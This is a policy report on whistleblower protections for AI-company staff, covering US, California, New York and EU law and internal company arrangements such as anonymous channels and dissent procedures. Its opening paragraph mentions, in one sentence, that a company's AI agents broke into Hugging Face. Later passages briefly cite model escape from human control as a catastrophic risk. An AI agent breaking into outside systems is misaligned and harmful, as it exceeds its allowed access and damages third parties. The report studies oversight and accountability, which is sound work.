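The United States has no single federal law that protects all whistleblowers. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only from government employees. Sayidali and colleagues say it is unclear whether US law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had warned a government body before the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

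### California's general law and Devin Kim's claims

California's main retaliation law, Labor Code section 1102.5, protects employees in every industry who tell a government agency, a manager or a colleague with the power to fix the problem about anything they have reasonable cause to believe breaks a law or regulation. According to the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1102.5*, this protection applies even when reporting such things is part of an employee's job, as it may be for safety researchers.

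The pathogen researcher can't name a law the model's release would break. According to a staff notice from CSUDH, a California state university, employees may also report unsafe working conditions, but only where employees' own health or safety is at stake. The law would protect her if she reported the pathogen leaking from a freezer in her office, but it doesn't cover a warning that a model might help someone release it in another city.

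Devin Kim's lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, try to get round this problem in his lawsuit against xAI. They connect his warnings that Grok was racially biased and might help with weapons to several laws he believed xAI might be breaking. These include a federal ban on teaching people to make explosives or weapons of mass destruction, and a California provision that nobody "should be discriminated against" in the design or use of AI systems. The lawyers also argue that xAI misled consumers by presenting Grok as safe and unbiased.

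Some of these connections are weak. The federal ban applies to someone who knows that the person they are teaching intends a violent crime, and a company rarely knows this about a chatbot's users. The word "should" makes the California provision read more like a statement of policy than a prohibition. But Kim doesn't have to prove that xAI broke any law, only that he had reasonable cause to believe it did.

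Kim makes five claims. Two are for retaliation, under section 1102.5 and a related section that protects the same reports. The third is that his dismissal violated public policy, and a statement of policy helps him more with this claim than with the first two. The fourth is under California's unfair competition law. In the fifth, he accuses xAI of acting in bad faith by dismissing him partly to stop his shares from vesting. That claim could succeed even if the court decides that no law protected his warnings. He wants compensation for lost pay and distress, punitive damages and his legal costs.

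The lawsuit suggests that the wording of an early complaint can matter a great deal. A researcher who writes to her manager that a release "may break the law against distributing weapons instructions" has a better claim under section 1102.5 than one who writes only that the same release is dangerous. Few researchers would think of this before a dispute begins.

### Why the burden of proof matters

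Even an employee who reported a clear violation has to show that the dismissal was connected to the report. The employer usually has the emails and personnel files that would show this, so the outcome can depend on which side has the burden of proof.

A California employee named Lawson tried to stop what he said was a scheme to mistint paint at his employer, PPG. The company dismissed him, citing poor performance. The trial court used an older test, under which PPG only had to state a legitimate reason for the dismissal and Lawson then had to show that this reason was a pretext. According to Seyfarth, a law firm, the court ruled against him because he had too little evidence of pretext.

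When Lawson appealed, the California Supreme Court decided that the trial court had used the wrong test. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc*, Justice Kruger (2022) described the test that has applied to section 1102.5 since 2003. The employee must first show that retaliation was more likely than not a contributing factor in the dismissal. The employer must then show by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. As Morrison Foerster's *California Supreme Court Clarifies Standards for Whistleblower Claims* explains, the employee no longer has to prove that the stated reason was a pretext.

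Suppose the pathogen researcher made a protected report, and her manager's angry email shows that it contributed to her dismissal. But she also took a confidential file home, and the judge thinks it as likely as not that the company would have dismissed her for that alone. She loses if she has to prove that it wouldn't have, because even odds are not enough, but she wins if the company has to prove to a high standard that it would have. To meet that standard, the company would have to disclose records showing that it dismissed other people who took files home. An employer that treats everyone alike should be able to do this if it keeps good records.

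The burden of proof can also affect whether a manager dismisses somebody. In the hiring-tool example, it cost the company $400,000 to keep the objector and fix the bias, but only $250,000 to dismiss them if a colleague could take over. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the objector would sue, and that losing the case would cost the company $1.5 million. If the objector has to prove pretext and has a 10% chance of winning, the expected cost of a lawsuit is $75,000. Dismissal then costs $325,000 in total, which is still cheaper than the fix. If the employer bears the burden and the objector's chance rises to 40%, the expected cost of a lawsuit is $300,000. That brings the total cost of dismissal to $550,000, so it is cheaper to keep the objector and fix the tool.

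This rule can hurt honest employers. A company that dismisses someone for real misconduct may lose the case if its managers never documented the misconduct, and an employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work has a reason to report something first. The rule probably also makes companies slower to dismiss people who deserve it.

### What California's AI safety law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) gives some protection to whistleblowers who report dangers that break no law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, two weeks after xAI dismissed Kim, and its whistleblower sections took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that train AI models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

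A "covered employee" at such a company may report that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a covered employee as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The pathogen researcher almost certainly qualifies. It is less clear which other staff do. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal think tank, notes that a broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, while a narrow one could include only part of the safety team. Contractors don't qualify, although companies often hire them to test models for dangers.

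A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The danger must also come from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. The bias that Kim reported in Grok would not count as a catastrophic risk, however many people it affected.

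The researcher's warning concerns a kind of weapon the law covers, but the company could still dispute it. The law excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in substantially similar form, and in her small trial, only a few more volunteers succeeded with the model than with a search engine. The company could therefore argue that the model added nothing. But the researcher needs only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, and her own trial is better support than most employees would have.

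The law may protect her better if she makes her narrower complaint, that nobody tested the filter. SB 53 requires large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. If her company's framework commits it to testing with the filter switched on, skipping those tests breaks the law. Under section 1102.5, any employee could then report the violation to any government agency without having to predict 50 deaths. SB 53 therefore protects employees better when they report that a company broke a commitment than when they report a danger it never promised to address.

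Whether the law protects her broader warning depends on who receives it. Under the text that FindLaw reproduces, SB 53 protects reports to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, her manager or another covered employee with power to investigate. It doesn't list the state's Office of Emergency Services, even though companies have to send their own incident reports there, and it doesn't protect a conversation with a journalist.

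Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. Anyone who uses it receives monthly updates, and the company's officers and directors see the reports and responses every quarter, except those that accuse them personally. This would get the researcher's data to the board even if her manager ignored it. But anonymity may not help her much, because only a few people know about the trial. LawAI also points out that an employee may use the channel in good faith, but the protection against retaliation requires reasonable cause. Someone who honestly reports a danger on thin evidence could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and dismissed them.

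SB 53 uses the same burden of proof as section 1102.5. A court can order temporary relief once there is reasonable cause to believe the company retaliated, and in deciding, it must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees. An appeal doesn't suspend the order. Temporary relief could matter more to the researcher than damages, since the model will be released long before any trial. A successful employee can recover legal fees, but the state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, a tenth of what one week's delay cost the company in the hiring-tool example.

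LawAI also questions how much officials could do with her report. The Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a release breaks no law, and no federal agency has established authority over such risks, so the release could go ahead even if the researcher kept her job.

### The dispute over the late amendments

Early drafts of SB 53 also protected contractors, board members and corporate officers, according to an investigation by the San Francisco Public Press. Amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 removed these groups. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the removal of contractors among several changes made to address opponents' concerns, along with a cut in the maximum penalty for violations from $10 million to $1 million.

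Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft of SB 53, complained that a whistleblower now needs "a crystal ball" to show how much damage a risk would cause. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, replied that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly against companies. He said his group also took seriously the companies' wish to protect trade secrets. The worry about trade secrets is reasonable for leaks to the press, but weaker for reports to the Attorney General, because SB 53 exempts those reports from public records requests.

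The law can protect employees before harm occurs, because it covers reports of a danger resulting from a risk, and a risk exists before anyone gets hurt. The investigation therefore goes too far in concluding that they have no protection until then. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, was more accurate when he said it applied "before or after" the harm. Rosenberg is right, however, that employees have to consider the size of a disaster. LawAI observes that a risk of 49 deaths apparently would not qualify.

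The researcher would qualify for protection more easily in New York, whose general whistleblower law covers any activity that an employee reasonably believes poses a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The law sets no minimum number of victims and also protects independent contractors. Employees normally have to try telling their employer before they go to an official, and the researcher has already told hers. New York passed its own AI safety law in December 2025 but added no whistleblower protections to it, so whistleblowers still rely on the general law.

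California's Attorney General must publish a first summary of reports from covered employees, with names removed, by January 2027. Very few reports could mean that employees have little to report, that they use internal channels instead, or that they don't trust the law to protect them.

### Reports to the securities regulator

US securities law prohibits anyone from acting to impede a person from contacting Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) staff about a possible securities violation. Under SEC Rule 21F-17, this includes enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement. Whistleblowers relied on this principle when they complained to the SEC about OpenAI's staff agreements in 2024.

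The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 over separation agreements that made departing staff give up their right to whistleblower rewards. Monolith had not stopped anyone from reporting, but the SEC objected that the agreements removed the financial incentive to report.

The pathogen researcher can use the rule only if her concern is also about investors. She may have a securities violation to report if her company has falsely told investors that it tests every model with its filters on, and if the truth would matter to their decisions. She has no such violation to report if the company has been honest with investors about a dangerous product. Reporting securities violations is a more useful option at Anthropic because of its stock-market listing in November 2026. A listed company tells investors far more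 about its risks, and federal law protects its employees when they report suspected securities violations to their managers as well as to the SEC.

An employee who reports through the correct channel can still lose their job. Attaullah Baig, who says he was head of security at WhatsApp, reported cybersecurity failures to the SEC and filed a retaliation complaint with the US Department of Labor. According to his lawsuit, described in Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing*, Meta dismissed him within two months after he told Mark Zuckerberg about the SEC report. Meta cited poor performance, which Baig calls a pretext. The timing helps his case, but Meta could counter it if the company had documented poor performance before his report.

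### The European Union's directive and the AI Act

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects a wider group, including contractors, shareholders, job applicants and board members. It also covers relatives and colleagues who might suffer retaliation at work. LawAI notes that SB 53 has no equivalent for family members, even though couples in the San Francisco area often both work in AI.

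The directive applies only to listed areas of EU law. Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, extends it to breaches of the Act from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which include hiring tools, but did not propose changing the date for Article 87. Postponing those rules still weakens the protection, because nobody can report a breach of a rule that does not yet apply.

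The directive, like section 1102.5, covers only breaches of law, but it defines a breach to include conduct that defeats "the object or the purpose" of the rules. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A release that is lawful in California might therefore break European law if the company never tested its main safeguard. The directive helps the researcher only if she works in the EU, because each member state must implement it through its own employment law. A researcher dismissed in San Francisco probably could not rely on it.

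If she worked in Dublin, the burden of proof would favour her more than under any of the other laws. She would only have to show that she made a protected report and then suffered a detriment, such as dismissal. The court would presume retaliation unless the company proved that it had acted on properly justified grounds. In California, she would first need evidence that her report contributed to the dismissal.

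The directive is also the only one of these laws with clear rules on going to the press. An employee may do so if they have reported to an authority and it has taken no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. They may go to the press immediately if they have reasonable grounds to believe that a breach poses an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. The researcher would have to rely on this exception because the release is two weeks away. A pathogen outbreak would be irreversible, but a court might not accept that a 10% estimate from one small trial made the danger imminent or manifest.

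The European AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, opened a reporting channel for breaches of the AI Act in November 2025. People can use it anonymously and in any official EU language. A researcher outside Europe can therefore send the office a warning, but may not be legally protected for doing so.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with bipartisan support. The bill would come closest to covering the researcher nationwide. According to a summary by Congress Docket, an "AI violation" would include any breach of federal AI law and a failure to respond to substantial dangers to public safety, health or national security. She would have to argue that the company had responded inadequately to a serious danger, but wouldn't need to identify a statute it had broken.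 Luskin makes the same point in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*.

The U.S. Congress bill *S. 1792* (2025) would protect people who report internally or to a regulator, the Attorney General, a law enforcement agency or a member of Congress. It would cover contractors and former employees. Its burden of proof comes from federal aviation law and works much like California's. The employee must show that the report contributed to the dismissal, and the employer must then justify the dismissal by clear and convincing evidence. The bill would also bar companies from forcing these disputes into private arbitration.

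Legisletter's *S. 1792* explains that an employee who won could get their job back and double their lost pay. For a well-paid AI researcher, the doubled pay may be worth less than it sounds. If she earns a salary of $400,000 a year and finds an equivalent job after three months, she has lost $100,000 and would receive $200,000. The developer in the earlier example had a job rent of $1.5 million, mostly in shares. Getting the old job back could restart the vesting of those shares, but many people would not want to return to a company they had sued.

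AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, wants the bill to follow the SEC's rule by banning agreements that discourage reporting, and to let courts step in before a case is over. It also wants the bill to protect people who go public when other routes have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. This last change would be the most contentious, for the same reasons as the similar demand in the "Right to Warn" letter.

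According to BillTrack50, the bill has not moved since it was referred to a Senate committee on the day Grassley introduced it. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes, often in December. If the final defence bill leaves the protections out and the original bill doesn't pass either, supporters will have to start again when a new Congress meets in January 2027.

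### Would other federal bills help or hurt?

Federal AI bills could weaken state protection before they replace it. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the draft Great American AI Act contains its own whistleblower protections. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would override state AI laws for three years. If Congress passed such an override without equally strong federal protection, the researcher could lose her rights under SB 53. Section 1102.5 would probably remain in force because it applies to all employers, but it wouldn't cover her warning about a lawful release.

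The main Senate negotiations could indirectly help researchers who report careless releases. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a plan to give AI developers a legal duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The plan would also let the government block unsafe releases and would override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published a text by mid-September. If the final law made careless releases illegal, section 1102.5 would protect a researcher who reported one, because it already covers reports of federal violations. A clear duty of care might therefore protect AI whistleblowers in California as much as a law written specifically for them.

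None of these plans looked close to passing in the autumn. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, described three other Senate bills with no timetable for a vote. Lau and colleagues reported that in September Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

The table applies each law to the researcher's original warning that a lawful release is dangerous.

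| Law | Telling her manager | Telling an official | Telling a journalist | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | No | No | No | She must reasonably believe the release breaks a law |
| California, SB 53 | Probably | Probably, if the Attorney General or a federal authority | No | Risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
| New York's general law | Yes | Yes, normally after telling her employer | No | Substantial and specific danger to the public |
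| US securities law | No | No | No | Protects her only if she reports a securities violation, such as misleading investors |
| EU directive with the AI Act | Only for a breach | Only for a breach | Only for a breach, after official inaction or in an emergency | She must work in the EU |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Probably | Probably | No | The company failed to respond to a substantial danger |

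## Which arrangements inside a company make dissent safer?

The law gives the pathogen researcher only patchy protection when she warns that a lawful release is dangerous, but her employer can promise her more than the law requires. Such a promise makes her more likely to speak up if it lowers her chance of dismissal, reduces what she would lose, or raises the chance that her warning changes the decision.

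| Arrangement | Chance of dismissal | Chance of changing the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous channel | Lower, if many people could have sent the report | Lower, unless investigators can ask the sender questions |
| Published non-retaliation policy | Slightly lower | Little change |
| Direct route to the board | Little change | Higher |
| Written rules on talking to outsiders | Lower | Higher, if the outsiders can act |
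| Right to decline a project | Lower | Little change, unless few others can do the work |
| Formal record of dissent | Slightly lower | Slightly higher |
| Authority to delay a release | Little change | Much higher |

None of these arrangements does much to reduce what people lose once a company has dismissed them. To reduce that loss, the company would have to let an objector's shares keep vesting while it investigated the complaint, or pay for an independent lawyer. Employers have a fair reason to hesitate, because these terms would also benefit people they dismiss for real misconduct.

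### Anonymous reporting

California's SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, as LawAI explains. OpenAI opened its own, the Integrity Line, in April 2024, before the law existed. Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the company can send questions to an anonymous reporter through the line without learning who they are.

Anonymity makes dissent safer, but it helps less if investigators can't ask the sender questions. The developer in the earlier example had to value preventing the harm at $17.5 million or more for objecting to be worthwhile. Suppose anonymity cuts the added risk of dismissal from 20% to 5% and the other costs from $50,000 to $10,000. The threshold falls to $4.25 million. But if being unable to question the sender reduces the chance of success from 2% to 1%, the threshold is $8.5 million.

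Anonymity works less well when only four people have seen the test results. It works better in aviation, where many pilots make similar mistakes. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, then set up a confidential reporting system. It handed the system to NASA in 1976 because pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the body that could take away their licences.

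NASA removes names from aviation safety reports before adding them to its database. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, so reporting lowers the pilot's risk. The system now receives about 100,000 reports a year, so pilots do use it, but the number of reports isn't evidence of how many crashes it has prevented. Because reporting is voluntary, the reports also can't be used to measure how often a problem occurs.

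AI companies could copy two features of this system fairly easily: a recipient who can't punish the sender, and leniency for people who promptly report their own mistakes. If Jasmine Wang's account of opening the OpenAI executive's email is right, a pilot in a comparable position would probably have kept their licence. The comparison doesn't hold when a researcher objects to a decision her managers made deliberately, because airlines and pilots both want to avoid crashes, whereas her managers may not think there is any danger.

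### What happens after a report arrives

OpenAI handles reports of misconduct differently from concerns about AI safety. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30. An investigator gathers documents, interviews people and tries to establish whether anyone broke a law or policy. After some kinds of cases, including retaliation, the company may check on the person who made the report 30 to 45 days later.

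If the pathogen researcher worked at OpenAI, her complaint would probably count as an AI safety concern. The Compliance team would work with specialists to check whether the right people had made the decision with enough information. It could then conclude that they had, or pass the matter to senior leaders, the internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation and sets no time limits for it.

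Compliance staff can establish whether somebody falsified expenses, but they can't judge whether a 10% estimate of danger is better than a 1% estimate. A compliance review could still help a researcher if her manager had hidden her trial results from the people approving the release. If they had read the results and disagreed with her, the review would probably end there.

Anthropic's published policy covers less. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that the policy covers only suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy and leaves other misconduct to policies that were not public. Reports go to the executive responsible for the scaling policy, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that executive. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also lists an emergency alert system and a general forum for safety suggestions, so staff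 have an easy way to raise concerns that aren't accusations.

Both companies leave executives or their staff in control of the first step. A direct route to independent directors would raise the chance of success most where the managers themselves are the problem. But directors who meet a few times a year know less about a model than the people who built it, and could spend their meetings on disputes a manager might have settled in an hour. One compromise would be to let staff write to a named director only after a set period, perhaps a week when a release is close.

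Internal channels can also expose the people who use them to retaliation. AIWI cites Securities and Exchange Commission figures showing that three-quarters of successful whistleblowers had first reported internally, as had 95% of those in documented retaliation cases. These figures don't show how much internal reporting raises the risk of retaliation, because the first covers only people who succeeded. Still, it makes sense that a company retaliates more often against people it knows have complained. AIWI advises staff to see an independent lawyer before they escalate a serious concern, which is good advice but adds to the expense of speaking up.

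### Which promises can outsiders check?

In July 2025 AIWI began a campaign, "Publish Your Policies", to get AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. AIWI's *AI Companies* sorts companies into levels by how much they disclose. Level 0 companies disclose little more than that a policy exists, level 1 companies publish the policy itself, and level 2 companies also publish evidence of how it works, such as staff surveys and the number of reports and retaliation complaints. One company, which The Information did not name, responded with a cease-and-desist letter.

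OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, and Anthropic published its own in December 2025. In January 2026, OpenAI replaced its 3-page policy with a 13-page one. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the new policy at least partly met 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations, though OpenAI said it had begun the revision before receiving them. The new policy still offers no appeal. AIWI also doubts whether an employee could enforce the policy's promises in court where no statute applies, since most American employment is at will.

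The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares more companies. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, scored each company's reporting system from 0 to 10 on 29 measures, using evidence up to 3 June 2026.

| Company | What it has published | Where AI safety concerns go | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A policy on breaches of its safety framework | The executive responsible for the framework, or the president | 5.7 |
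| Google DeepMind | No policy of its own; Google's code of conduct applies | Not published | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | A full policy | Compliance, which may pass them to leaders or a board committee | 5.4 |
| Meta | A code of conduct and a harassment policy | Senior AI executives, under a procedure still in preparation | 4.7 |
| xAI | No policy | Not published | 1.0 |

The top three companies' scores are too close to rank. Google DeepMind hasn't published a policy but scored higher than OpenAI because the institute also gave credit for answers to a private survey. Google got full marks for protecting responsible disclosure to the media, for example, but its employees can't read that promise in any public document. The institute gave a zero where it found no information, so a zero doesn't prove that a protection is missing. OpenAI's zero for anonymous two-way reporting contradicts the company's own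 policy and is probably a mistake.

Outsiders can check whether a company has made a promise and worded it clearly, and sometimes whether the company breaks it. Meta's written promises scored fairly well, but the institute notes that the company has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir. She faces fines of $50,000 for each breach. Meta is relying on a contract she signed when she left, as employers are generally entitled to do, but its current staff can see that signing one could expose them to similar penalties.

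A promise not to retaliate is much harder to check, since a manager can give an objector dull work or a poor review without admitting the real reason. OpenAI's definition of retaliation covers isolating somebody or reducing their responsibilities, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management." Employers need that exception, but a manager with a grudge could use it to disguise retaliation. One anonymous employee told AIWI that using official channels would probably bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination."

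None of the five companies publishes regular figures on how its system performs. Anthropic has promised to monitor compliance with its policy through internal and external reviews, and has informally shared some information with METR about the channel's use. AIWI cites a study of about 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on whistleblowing, so the practice is workable. In a team of a dozen people, even the number of reports might identify someone, so a company could reasonably combine figures from several teams or years.

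### Is a large number of reports a good sign?

If one AI company publishes ten times as many safety reports as a rival of the same size, it could be more dangerous, or its staff could be less afraid to report problems. Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard, faced the same question when she studied medication errors in eight units at two hospitals. In a 1996 paper, she reported that units with better leadership and teamwork had recorded more errors. An assistant who didn't know the error rates then observed the units and found that staff in units with high rates talked more openly about mistakes. The better-led units probably recorded more errors because their staff were more willing to report them.

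In 1999 Edmondson published a study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company. She defined psychological safety as a team's shared belief that its members can safely take risks with one another, such as admitting a mistake or asking for help. Teams with more of it discussed errors and sought feedback more often, and managers and others who received their work rated their performance higher. Edmondson measured everything at about the same time, so success may also have made some teams feel safer.

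In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) studied nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. The data came from a firm that runs such systems. Companies whose staff used the systems more had fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits. In an earlier summary of the work, companies one standard deviation above average in use of the system had about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and paid about 20% less in settlements over three years.

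This gives employers a commercial reason to welcome complaints, but it doesn't show that complaints caused the savings. A well-run company may both listen to its staff and break fewer laws. Lawsuits are also a poor measure of the danger that worries the pathogen researcher, because a company could go years without one and then release a model that causes a disaster.

Edmondson's findings apply best to ordinary safety work, such as an engineer admitting that a test was faulty. They apply less well to a dispute over a launch, because a researcher may trust her whole team and still fear an executive three levels above it. The Future of Life Institute suggests that AI companies publish an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. If a company receives few reports, the survey would help outsiders judge whether staff are afraid to speak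 or have little to report. But most staff could feel safe while the safety team does not, so the company should publish that team's answers separately if the team is large enough to keep them anonymous.

### Declining, recording and delaying

The institute's 29 measures don't cover the right to decline a project, a formal record of dissent or the authority to delay a release. Those three protections address the researcher's situation more directly than a hotline does, because her manager already knows what she thinks.

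OpenAI's policy protects people who refuse to take part in misconduct, but it would not usually cover someone who refuses to work on a lawful release they think is reckless. A broader right to decline would let the researcher move to another project and keep her job and unvested shares. In the hiring-tool example, moving the objector cost the company $100,000, while dismissal cost $250,000. The company could limit the right to serious objections and require reasonable notice. It would also need an exception for the rare employee whom nobody could replace in time, although that employee's refusal is the most likely to change anything. Other employees could follow their conscience without harming their careers, but their refusal would not delay the release.

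The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a more developed procedure for staff who disagree with a decision. An employee who can't settle a disagreement informally can submit a written "differing professional opinion". A three-person panel, including one member chosen from names the employee proposes, reviews it and reports to a senior manager, who decides. The employee can appeal to a more senior official. Under a separate procedure, staff who object to a document can withhold their agreement and have their reasons recorded alongside management's reply.

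In July 2013 an NRC inspector, Michael Peck, used the first procedure to argue that Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant in California, should shut down until its owner proved it could withstand earthquakes on newly discovered faults. The NRC rejected his opinion and, in September 2014, his appeal. He got a detailed answer and still worked for the agency, but the process took about 14 months, and the plant kept running throughout. Other NRC staff who used its dissent procedures have complained that they later received poor appraisals or were excluded from work.

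The NRC is a regulator with no product to sell, and its civil servants are harder to dismiss than an engineer in California. An AI company could copy the NRC's procedure more easily than those conditions, but would have to make it much faster. For a release two weeks away, the researcher might write two pages, name one of three reviewers and get a written answer within five working days. The manager would then have to sign an explanation of why nobody had tested the filter. If the company later dismissed the researcher, she would have a dated record of what she had said and who had read it.

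A plaintiff's lawyer may read written dissent after an accident, and executives who fear this might discourage people from writing anything down. But a record of a serious objection with a careful reply is also good evidence that the company took the risk seriously.

Authority to delay a release has the largest effect on the decision and is the hardest for a company to grant. In the earlier example, 20 people who each had a 5% chance of objecting would have stopped 64% of projects if every objection was final. If objections could instead delay a project only once, for one week, at a cost of $100,000, the average cost would be $64,000 per project, and the pathogen researcher would get an extra week to test the filter. Delaying a leading AI model by a week could cost far more, so a company might let only the safety team call for a delay, or require two signatures.

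Before Google releases a model with dangerous capabilities, its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires an assessment of whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The framework's one-paragraph governance section describes responsibilities as "clearly defined and allocated across all levels" but does not identify the person or committee that can refuse a release. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, but the company's leaders can overrule it, a power the Future of Life Institute wants them to give up. A company could let executives make the final decision but require them to notify the board in writing before the release whenever they overrule such a group.

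### Does a trust or foundation change whom the employee works for?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both put a body with a public mission above their executives. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five members with no financial stake in the company. According to the institute's summary, which predates the stock-market listing, the trustees choose and remove a growing share of the directors, eventually a majority, and also select new trustees. Large enough majorities of stockholders can change the arrangement.

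OpenAI is now a public benefit corporation too, controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, whose Safety and Security Committee oversees safety across the company. The foundation also held shares worth about $130 billion after the October 2025 restructuring. It plans to spend its money on health and on protection against AI's risks, so a delay that cut OpenAI's value would leave it less to spend on both. Anthropic's trustees have less of this conflict of interest.

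Neither body hires engineers, sets their pay or dismisses them. The trust or foundation is another party above the employer, but a developer's main principal from day to day is still the manager. The body would matter more to developers if staff could take concerns to it without permission and it could order management to act. At OpenAI, a safety concern raised under the policy reaches the committee only if Compliance, and anyone who handles the concern afterwards, passes it on. At Anthropic, the published route leads to two executives. The quarterly reports to directors that SB 53 requires partly make up for this, but a release can easily happen between reports.

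Public benefit status gives employees even less direct power. Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue directors for failing to balance profit against the mission. At a listed company, the stockholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Many Anthropic employees probably own that much, so they could sue as stockholders. They would have little chance of winning, because the law protects directors who made an informed, disinterested decision that a sensible person could have approved.

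A company can also drop its benefit corporation status. The institute reports that xAI became a benefit corporation in 2023 and gave up the status in May 2024, but continued to describe itself as one in court. A developer who joined because of that status might not have known it was gone.

These structures can still matter when the people in them use their powers. OpenAI's directors used theirs to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but the staff forced them to reverse the decision. Directors are more likely to succeed if they have evidence they can show employees, and a working channel for concerns is one way to collect it.

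### Outside evaluators as a route for concerns

Unlike any internal committee, a third-party evaluator, an independent organisation that examines a company's models or safety practices, has staff who understand the researcher's trial and don't report to her manager. If they work inside the company, she can also explain the problem to them without sending a confidential file outside.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. OpenAI announced on 22 September that outside groups would assess its models during training as well as before release. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, noted that the company had not named a partner or set terms of access.

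On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four research organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Its rules for them cover work in a secure area on site, conversations with employees, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Transluce agreed to a six-week pilot in which its staff would work at OpenAI and review the company's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

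Many safety researchers thought this fell far short of the promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them, but agreed that the pilot did not provide employee-level access. That access matters to a worried developer because an employee who hears about a problem over lunch can look into it the same afternoon, whereas a visitor with six weeks and a fixed subject may have to leave it alone. OpenAI has reasons to start small, since every additional person with broad access could leak the design of an unreleased model, and a pilot can expand.

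Outside evaluators depend on the company too. OpenAI can't dismiss METR's staff, but it can decline to invite METR back, and an organisation that hopes to return may soften its criticism. A contract with a fixed term and an agreed right to publish would reduce this pressure.

A researcher also has to know whether she may talk to people outside the company. OpenAI's policy lets staff report to government authorities without telling the company first, but lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. When it published the policy, OpenAI (2026) said staff still may not reveal trade secrets except in disclosures the law protects. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic and Google full marks for protecting people who report AI risks to outside safety bodies, and gave OpenAI zero. Korbak and Balesni say they lost their jobs at OpenAI because of their contacts with such organisations.

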